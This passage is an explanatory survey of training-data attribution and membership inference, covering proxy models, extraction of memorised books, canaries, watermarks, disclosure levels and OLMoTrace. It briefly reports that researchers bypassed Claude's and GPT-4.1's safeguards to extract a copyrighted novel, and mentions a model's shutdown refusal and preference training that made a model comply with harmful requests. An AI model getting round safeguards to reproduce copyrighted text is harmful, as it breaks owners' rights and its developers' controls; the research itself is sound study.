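Commercial models are too large for most outsiders to train a proxy of similar size. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) studied how much smaller a proxy can be in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they computed TRAK scores on ResNets of different widths and tested them against the largest one. The LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 for proxies 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it dropped sharply only when proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller.

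Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with 57 million and 760 million weights on ten different text collections and compared their losses on six tests. Collections that were good for the small model were generally good for the large one, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. For a still smaller model, which used 370 times less than the large one, the match was weaker on two question-answering tests. Zhang and colleagues cite these ratios as evidence that small proxies can reproduce attribution scores, but the language experiments compared whole collections, and Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution only on image classifiers.

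Even when comparing whole datasets, a small proxy model can give misleading results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 on two versions of the same web text and found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. With a very small learning rate, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets matched that of a carefully tuned larger model almost perfectly. This is because small training steps change the loss mainly through the agreement between gradients, while curvature matters more in larger steps.

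Evidence on individual texts is less encouraging. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compared how strongly each training example influenced different language models fine-tuned on the same harmful advice. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between most models was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. The correlation between two training runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering one model's training data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using the model's own scores. The paper found no clear sign that correlations were higher between models from the same family.

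These models had the same fine-tuning data but different pretraining data, so they don't show what would happen if a proxy shared both. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also suggests that pretraining data may explain why influential examples behaved differently in the four models it studied.

The shutdown refusal shows how a small proxy could miss abstract connections. The model that mostly found passages sharing words with the refusal was only 64 times smaller than the one that found the Hal scene, a difference well within the range that worked for images. *Under the Influence* likewise predicts that larger models will reveal more abstract connections for some kinds of sentence but not others. A novelist who relied on a small proxy might find texts that share phrases with a chatbot's answer but miss those that share its theme.

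### What the low scores mean

Nearly all of these scores are far below 1, partly because retraining is noisy. Two training runs on the same data give different models, since the starting weights or the order of the examples differ. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this lowers the measured correlation:

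measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the data, and R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they estimated λ at 3.43. With one retraining per subset, as in Zhang and colleagues' design, this noise would cut the correlation by more than half. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, λ was 0.39, which would cut it by about 15%.

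Noise therefore doesn't explain most of GPT-2's low score. Attribution on GPT-2 can be more accurate than TRAK's 0.169, since Vary and colleagues reached 0.464 on the same fine-tuning task with EK-FAC. They averaged EK-FAC's scores over ten trained models and the outputs over five retrainings. But Zhang and colleagues tested their proxies only with TRAK, and a more accurate method might lose more accuracy when a proxy replaces the target.

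The LDS also tests an easier task than many outsiders face. It usually measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing half the training data, whereas a novelist wants to know about one book. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) varied the fraction of data removed and found that every method's correlations dropped significantly when only a single example was removed.

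The LDS also doesn't test attribution for one particular model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain it in *MAGIC*. If chance events in training affect the result, the data alone can't account for it, so standard methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. To study a specific model, researchers must hold the starting weights and data order fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom did this and removed random 1% portions of the training data. Their predictions correlated with the actual losses at 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model they fine-tuned.

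An outsider with a proxy model can't repeat a developer's training run in this way. The proxy can at best show what tends to happen when a similar model trains on the same data, but an author seeking payment from a chatbot's developer needs to know what happened in that chatbot's training.

Full access doesn't guarantee success either. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) attempted exact attribution over the whole training run of a model with 86 million weights. Nearly 45% of the scores overflowed, and after a fix the correlations were 0.22 and 0.17, statistically no better than chance. The method reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 over short stretches of training with large batches.

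Researchers have begun to run the LDS test on larger pretrained models. *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets of pretraining data and models with up to 1.38 billion weights. The largest model was trained on 18.2 billion tokens, far fewer than OLMo. A word-matching method that needs no model scored about 0.09 in that study.

### The data that a proxy still needs

A small proxy doesn't have to train on every example, but attribution still requires scoring every candidate. In Khaddaj and colleagues' cost estimates, a language model with 125 million weights trains on 1.33 million sequences, and TRAK then computes gradients for 80 million. An outsider with a representative sample might therefore train a decent proxy, but could not rank the examples outside the sample.

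Zhang and colleagues trained each proxy on a random half of the target's own training set, and combined five or ten such models for each proxy design. They needed the full set to draw the halves and to score every example. For GPT-2, that set was the fine-tuning passages, not its pretraining text. They didn't train a proxy on a similar collection from another source, so their results don't measure how much accuracy an outsider would lose by guessing at the data as well as the model.

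They could also check their proxies against copies of the target retrained on 50 subsets. Outsiders have no such copies of a closed model and can't make them without the developer's training settings. A novelist with the entire training set could use a proxy to rank its texts, but couldn't directly measure how well the ranking fits the chatbot.

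## What can be learned about training data that is not disclosed

A novelist who wants to know whether a commercial chatbot was trained on their book usually has access to neither its training set nor its weights. The developer could settle this by granting what *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls membership access, a yes-or-no answer to whether a given document is in the set. Without that access, the novelist has to work from the model itself, most commonly through membership inference.

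### Membership inference

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) posed the problem of determining whether a record was in a machine learning model's training data. They tested classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where even the presence of someone's record is sensitive.

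A membership test computes a score, s(x; f), for a text x and classifies x as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. An attribution score, τ(z, S; f), also depends on z, the output someone wants to explain. The membership score does not depend on z, so a novelist who tests a novel gets the same result whichever of the chatbot's answers they are asking about. The model may have trained on the novel even if the novel had no noticeable effect on that answer.

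For language models, the simplest score is the loss on x, since models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better. They also predict plain or formulaic text well even if they did not train on it, so researchers correct for how easy the text is to predict. The Zlib method compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. A stronger correction uses reference models that did not train on x. If the model being tested predicts x much better than they do, training on x is a likely reason.

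Researchers usually report the results as an AUC, the probability that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well the stronger kind of test can work. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on public web text. In each experiment, they trained every reference model on a random half of a fixed pool, so about half of the models had seen any given text. With 128 reference models per test, and one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Ten passes through the data raised one model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. For many individual texts, the verdict was close to a coin flip and could change with the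 order of the training data.

An outsider would probably do worse, because Hayes and colleagues drew their reference data from the same pool as the target model's training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods that need less compute on OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. It matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, and checked that a classifier given only the words could not tell the groups apart. The best AUC was 0.68, and Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, reached it. The more effective methods averaged 0.88 on a curated set of school maths problems but 0.50 on academic papers. Without the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. A high score on unmatched texts may therefore reflect their topic or date more than their membership.

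### One document or a whole collection

The cleanest measurement of a single document's effect on a model comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with some documents swapped in. These came from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random for training. The reference was the Allen Institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the swaps.

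The main comparison used 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model. In 85.4% of the pairs, the document inserted into the training data became more predictable than its partner. One exposure therefore leaves a trace, but the traces vary so much that they rarely identify a document. The AUC was 0.767, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents not used in training, the test identified 3.8% of those that were. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, it identified 52% of the training documents among posts from a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% among full scientific papers.

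The test detects documents much more often when they are repeated in training. Among scientific papers, it detected about 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures are rough because there were only around 100 pairs at each level. Later training weakens the effect of earlier documents. Those inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

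Dataset inference combines weak evidence about many documents, which can add up to strong evidence about the whole set. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a version by Maini and colleagues that combines several scores for each text and then tests the set as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the move towards such methods to the growth of models and training sets, which weakened the signal from single texts.

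Banaei and colleagues' results show how fast the evidence accumulates. The difference within a pair averaged 0.0221 in log-likelihood per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, a ratio of about 0.71. When we average over m pairs, the noise shrinks by √m, so the average lies about 0.71√m standard errors above zero. An 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 2.49 standard errors. That gives

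m = (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles would have no shortage of material.

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the reference model. The test needed 87 pairs with a public checkpoint from before the final stage, but only 14 with a model retrained from the same recipe in a different data order. Anyone who can train that second model already has OLMo's data and can look the documents up.

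A bigger collection doesn't fix a badly chosen comparison either. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers, and papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out also became more predictable, by 0.0421. Inserting a paper added only 0.0232 to that effect. Someone who compared the newspaper's articles with texts of another kind could therefore mistake training on similar journalism for training on the newspaper.

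Even a sound result concerns the collection as a whole. It identifies neither the articles the developer used nor the answers they affected.

### What a positive result is worth

When a test flags a document as training data, the flag is stronger evidence if more of the tested documents were used in training. Suppose a test flags 50% of the documents that were used and 5% of those that were not. If the developer used 100 of the 1,000 documents tested, the test would flag about 50 that were used and 45 that were not, so about 53% of the flagged documents would be training data.

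| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not used | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 95 flagged documents (53%) were in the training set. If the developer had trained on only 10 of the 1,000 documents, the test would flag 5 of them and about 50 others, so about 9% of the flagged documents would be in the training set.

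A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50/5, or 10, so odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99.

This hypothetical test is much better than the one Banaei and colleagues ran on single documents, where a flag at the 1% threshold multiplied the odds of membership by only 3.8. They calculated that fewer than 1% of flags would be correct if 0.2% of the tested documents were members. The figure rises to 79% if half were members. A novelist rarely knows which case applies, because developers don't disclose what share of novels they used.

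### Why membership inference falls short of proof

The 5% false-positive rate in the table is an assumption. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody outside the company can establish that rate for a large commercial model, so the test cannot convince a judge.

To support an accusation against a developer, the novelist must show that the model's score on the novel would be very unlikely if the model had not trained on it. The direct way is to train many models on the same data without the novel and see how often they score as high on it. But the novelist doesn't know the data or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the training runs.

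Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text usually estimate their false-positive rate from other texts known not to be in the training data. One problem is that the rate may differ between those texts and the one being tested. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine a text that models predict well half the time without training on it, while they never predict the comparison texts well. The estimated false-positive rate would then be zero, although the true rate for that text is 50%.

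Comparable texts are also hard to find. Text published after the model's training cutoff is outside the training set, but it also mentions newer events, and a model may predict it less accurately for that reason alone. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they only help owners of recent work. The developer may also have collected that source long before the official cutoff, in which case the texts from just before the cutoff were not used in training either.

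Maini and colleagues suggested testing whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing it with the author's unpublished drafts. But finished texts differ from drafts, and publication leads other people to write about the text. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web with every passage of the novels removed would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. Measuring the test's false-positive rate properly would require replacing Harry with Leo across the whole web and retraining the model.

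In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a court case in which an auditor presents a membership test as evidence that a model was trained on a particular example. The developer responds by showing that the same test often flags examples that closely resemble the training data but were not part of it. The paper concludes that such tests can identify a group of similar examples the model has memorised, but not which particular example it was trained on.

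The argument is convincing for closed models. Banaei and colleagues could measure their false-positive rate only because the Allen Institute had released the data, the training recipe and a nearly identical model. But the argument concerns proof, and a test with an unknown error rate may still be enough reason to ask a developer for records. Zhang, Das and colleagues themselves accept using membership inference to narrow a long list that people will then check by other means.

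### Canaries and watermarks

Data owners who plan ahead can test whether a model was trained on their data, with a known false-positive rate and without retraining anything. They do this by planting a canary in the data, a random string that would not otherwise be expected in the training set.

Suppose a publisher draws one string by lot from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page. Once the model is out, the publisher measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model never trained on the page, the real string is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. The chance that it lands in the top k of a list X is therefore at most

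k / |X|

so a place in the top ten has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This holds whatever else is in the training set. It does require that the draw really was random and that the string influenced nothing else on the web, which is plausible for gibberish that only a crawler would read.

The coin flips in Banaei and colleagues' experiment apply the same principle to pairs of real candidate documents. At the experiment's success rate, about 11 of 13 pairs should be classified correctly, and random guessing would get 11 or more right only about 1% of the time.

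A canary with a low false-positive rate can still fail to reveal that a page was used in training. One exposure to an ordinary document is hard to detect, so a string that appears on only one page may leave too little trace, and the developer's cleaning software may remove it before training. The publisher also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each string, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Canaries can't help with anything already published without one.

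Watermarks spread the random signal through the wording instead. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that this can work even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. They give an example of a watermarked passage with 28 green tokens, where about 9 would be normal. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Few novelists would use this method, though, because a language model would have to choose some of their words.

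Both techniques can provide good evidence that marked text was in the training data, but they don't help explain chatbot answers unrelated to that text.

### Extraction of memorised text

A model sometimes reproduces some of its training data. In extraction, researchers prompt a model, compare its output with a known text, and count only long stretches that match almost word for word.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs recovered the following shares of the book:

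| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation across 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

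A model's reproduction of a long passage is much stronger evidence that it was trained on that passage than a membership score is. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If each token in a 50-token passage had only two plausible choices, there would still be about 10¹⁵ possible passages, so a match after a few thousand prompts would be very unlikely to happen by chance. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two American copyright cases over the training of language models remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs.

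Failure to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership test rated most likely to be in the training set, and 713 of them were. They could not realistically extract any of them, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Extraction comes closest to attribution when the output is a copy. If a chatbot recites a page of a novel, the novel is the obvious source, but the training data may have included that page in an e-book, a pirated copy and a hundred quotations. Extraction doesn't show how much each of these contributed. An output like the shutdown refusal can't be traced by matching text, because it shared hardly any wording with the passages that most influenced it.

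### Reciting a text that was removed

Reproducing a passage word for word doesn't conclusively show that a model was trained on that exact passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token sequences that each model could finish word for word from the first half (151,598 for the model with 1.6 billion weights). They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models could still finish up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

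Near-duplicates that the deletion missed are most of the explanation. The researchers found them for every surviving sequence they looked up. When they used a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch sharing even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, about 1% survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

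Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning models on corrupted copies of recent passages of about 1,000 characters. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones so that no long phrase survived. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the original text verbatim.

These results expose a problem with the usual definition of membership, which counts a text as a member if it shares at least one run of n consecutive tokens with the training data. If n is 50, a passage with a few altered words is a non-member, even though the model may recite the original perfectly. Lowering n to 5 makes almost any ordinary paragraph a member. No value in between works for every text, and a developer could exploit whichever one a regulator picked. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*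 (2026) raises the same difficulty for membership tests, since a paraphrase may keep everything sensitive in a text without matching it.

A developer could therefore truthfully deny that a passage is in the training set even though its chatbot recites it. Long recitations are still excellent evidence that the novelist's words reached the model somehow, but weaker evidence of which file the developer copied. Attribution with the full training set avoids some of this difficulty because it can score a near-duplicate separately, whether or not anyone would consider it the same text.

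### Recovering likely training data from weights

Many developers publish the weights of both a base model and a fine-tuned version but keep the fine-tuning data private. The difference between the two sets of weights reflects the combined effect of that data, which gives researchers another way to study it.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a base model's weights and its fine-tuned version's weights to choose substitutes for the training data from public text. They computed each candidate passage's gradient and selected passages one at a time, so that training on them would move the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's. For classification tasks, they used the fine-tuned model to label the passages.

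One test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. The method chose 1,000 passages from 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, none of which were in the real training set. A new model trained on the chosen passages sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. The gap between the chosen passages and the real data was wider on other tasks. For film reviews, accuracy was 64% with the chosen passages and 81% with the real data. With a Llama model fine-tuned on web text, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

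The method found texts that have a similar effect to the originals but need not resemble them. In the Llama test, the chosen texts and a random selection were almost the same measured distance from the real ones. The same problem arises with the program that outputs a mean. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 give the same output as 1, 3 and 8, but removing the largest number changes the output by a different amount in each case. Attribution scores computed on a substitute set would therefore describe the substitutes rather than the original training data.

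Results improved when Morris and colleagues mixed real training examples into the pool, which suggests that the method can help find the originals when the pool contains them. But the method applies only to fine-tuning data, requires the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and searches for texts that explain the whole change in the model rather than a particular output.

### Where the candidates come from

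Membership inference and dataset inference can only test texts that someone already suspects were used in training. Someone who plants a canary already knows which text to test. Morris and colleagues' method narrows a list of candidate texts but can't add to it, so an outsider must first guess which public collection resembles the private training data. Ahmed and colleagues also began with particular books in mind.

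Extraction can work without first guessing which texts were in the training data. Researchers can have a model generate a very large number of texts, use a membership test to pick out those likely to be training data, and check them against known documents. Zhang, Das and colleagues describe earlier studies that did this. Of these methods, only extraction can find a training text nobody had thought of, but it finds only text the model can reproduce. It would find the Hal scene only if the model had memorised it, which has little to do with whether the scene influenced the refusal.

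A novelist can still use extraction on a model with open weights. If the model reproduces long stretches of the novel, that is evidence that the novel was used in training, which an influence score doesn't provide. The novelist still wouldn't know how the novel's influence ranks against that of other training examples, because extraction can't recover all of them. This also limits checks on a developer's published list of sources. Shen and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to verify that such a list is complete without knowing which missing items to test for.

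## Degrees of disclosure, and attribution on public training sets

Developers could spare outsiders most of this work by disclosing their training data. Disclosure can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to the complete text of the data, and Shen and colleagues divide it into five levels. If a novelist asks whether her book shaped a chatbot's answer, and by how much, what she can find out depends on the level of disclosure.

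| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | The size of the dataset, its types of source, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | The model trained on books, perhaps including copyrighted ones |
| Supply-chain information | Where the data came from, when and under what licences, which vendors supplied it and who labelled it | Her book may be in a collection that the developer bought or downloaded |
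| Membership access | A yes or no for any document someone submits | Her book was in the training data, or it wasn't |
| Subset access | Part of the data, such as samples or any public datasets it includes | At best, roughly how her book's influence compares with the rest |
| Full data access | The whole dataset for at least one part of training | How her book ranks among all the examples, and its share of the total influence |

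The conclusions about influence also require the model's weights or a good proxy.

Summary disclosure usually means these two kinds of description, and neither gives the novelist any text to score except her own. Supply-chain information can still be very useful if it names a collection she can search. Meta used Books3, a downloadable collection of books, to train its first Llama model, and this came up in a copyright lawsuit, according to Yacine Jernite's 2023 Hugging Face memo *Training Data Transparency in AI*. An author who finds her novel in Books3 has good reason to think that Llama trained on it, although Meta may have filtered some books out.

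With membership access, she can ask whether her book was in the training set instead of having to infer it. If it was and the weights are public, she could estimate its influence, and she could do the same for other books. But she can only ask about texts she already has in mind, and most of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents are web pages she has never heard of.

A "no" is harder to interpret because a service that searches only for exact copies could miss a scan of her novel with a few misread words.

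### How far a sample can go

Subset access could tell the novelist something about her rank, provided the developer draws the subset at random. Suppose she receives n random documents, scores them all, and finds that none scores higher than her book. If a fraction q of the whole training set scores higher, the chance that the sample misses all of it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

This chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so she can be 95% confident that no more than 3/n of the training set outranks her book. If n is a million, that limit is three in a million, which is still more than 9,000 of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents, so her book could be the most influential document or the nine-thousandth.

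Her share of the total influence is harder to estimate, because a random sample could easily miss the few passages that account for much of it. She can't estimate either figure from samples the developer picked to illustrate what the data look like.

Scoring every example requires full data access, either for the novelist or for an auditor or developer who runs the calculation for her. But Shen and colleagues count a release as full data access if it covers at least one component of training. If a developer published all its pretraining text but kept its fine-tuning dialogues private, the novelist could rank her book against the rest of the pretraining text but not against the dialogues.

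### What different policy goals require

Shen and colleagues also work out the least disclosure that would serve each of the goals behind data transparency policy. These are some of their answers:

| Goal | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Choose products that do not use personal data | Dataset information |
| Check that the developer complied with licences | Supply-chain information |
| Choose services that pay data workers fairly | Supply-chain information |
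| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | Membership access |
| Protect a creator's copyright | Membership access |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | Membership access |
| Judge whether the data represent a population | Subset or full data access |

They found that no current policy mandates membership access, so people have no legal means of checking for their own data this way. The laws they examined mostly require descriptions of the training data. A novelist can learn from such a description that a model was trained on copyrighted material, but because a great many books are copyrighted, she still can't tell whether hers was included.

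Their main table doesn't list attribution as a goal. If it did, a royalty based on each book's share of influence would belong in the bottom row and would need the full data instead of a sample. Membership access might be enough for a flat payment to every author whose book the developer used.

Someone also has to check that the disclosures are true. Checking a membership service's answers requires the training data, so the novelist would have to trust either the developer or an inspector who has seen the data. Shen and colleagues add that disclosure alone does not help creators. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, an author who learns that her book was in the training set may have no legal claim.

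### How OLMoTrace searches the training data

The OLMo models show what people can do with full data access. OLMoTrace, the tool that matches their responses to their training data, depends on sorting the data in advance. Liu and colleagues use a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of every place in the text where a reader could start reading. For a training set consisting only of "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

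1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose a model writes "on the mat she slept". This falls between entries 3 and 4 in alphabetical order. Entries with the same beginning are always next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. Entry 3 shares "on the mat" and entry 4 shares no opening words, so the longest match is "on the mat".

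Each step of the search halves the part of the list that remains, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace then processes a response as follows:

1. It searches from every token in the response and keeps the longest matches, dropping any that lie inside a longer one. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 for a typical response of 458 tokens.
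3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match. If more than ten contain the match, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping matches, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they fit the user's question and the response.

The service runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so a fair number of the documents users see have little to do with the response.

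The Allen Institute has published only part of the tool's code. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, wrote their own version and used it on OLMo 3, a newer model with about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The index took up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build, or about six weeks on a machine with 64 processors. A university could build such an index, but a novelist would have to use someone else's, even though the data are public.

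### Why a match does not measure influence

Text that the model didn't write can also match its training data. Barmina and colleagues took 2,000 everyday English sentences, written by volunteers, from a public website and found 826 of them in full in OLMo 3's pretraining data. Some pages in that data may have copied the sentences from the website, but no OLMo model wrote them. So when a model produces an ordinary sentence and OLMoTrace finds it in a document, the model needn't have learned it from that document, or from any single one.

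OLMoTrace can also miss a real source if the model has changed a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks up the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It did better than that method only on very short snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

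A match to training text may not cover the part of a response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so a low share is expected, but the matches still don't explain the decision.

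Influence methods aren't always better at finding a source, though. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. Keyword search did well throughout, because the documents contained distinctive made-up names. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% over the same change.

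Part of the problem was the way these methods measure loss. They use −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The paper compares this with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], and shows that the two gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

If the model has learned a fact and gives the key token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that state the fact then contribute almost nothing to the score, while the rest of the document adds noise. Across several methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the score used log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

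It is easier to test whether an attribution method finds the documents that state a fact than whether it measures influence in general, because the correct documents are known. Such a test wouldn't show how much a novel shaped the tone of a chatbot's reply. To measure that, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model.

### Changing the data and retraining

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports an experiment of this kind on OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). In one late stage of training, OLMo learned from pairs of replies in which one was marked as better. Afterwards it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused.

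The researchers calculated a direction of change by comparing the model's internal activity on the old and new replies to such requests. They calculated a direction in the same way for the better and worse replies in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first one. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut the unwanted behaviour by 63%, and swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the highest-ranked pairs cut it by 78%.

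Ranking the pairs this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another model read them all. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but worse when they removed more. The experiment is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs together caused much of the behaviour, though it doesn't measure the effect of any one pair.

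Goodfire could do this because the Allen Institute had published the individual replies and the model from just before that stage. Goodfire's later *Predictive data debugging* used the roughly 260,000 reply pairs released with OLMo 3. Ai2 (2026), as the Allen Institute now calls itself, credits the success of that work to its open data, intermediate models and training recipes. The institute has an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders couldn't have deleted or relabelled examples they didn't have.

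Other experiments on open models have been less successful. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For almost every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples used wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such wording any less.

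Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo learned most of these behaviours in an earlier stage of training, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. When they fine-tuned on only coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. When they started from a version of the model that hadn't been through the earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better. They used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, on about 1% of the usual data, so the results may not apply to the full training run. If their explanation is right, though, someone with every fine-tuning example could still lack the examples that taught the model most of these behaviours.

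The methods may also be at fault. Rosser and Lee ran a check in which half of the 12,000 training examples were known to cause misaligned answers. The model gave such answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it only to 12.2%. When another language model read the examples and chose which to remove, the rate fell to zero.

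*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports experiments on two OLMo 2 models and two other open-weight models. The researchers looked for fine-tuning examples that affected how often a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the most influential 2.5%, or counting them twice, had unstable effects that were sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed the behaviour reliably, and by more than rewriting random examples did. So the rankings identified examples that mattered, but they didn't predict the effect of removing them, which is what an influence function is supposed to estimate.

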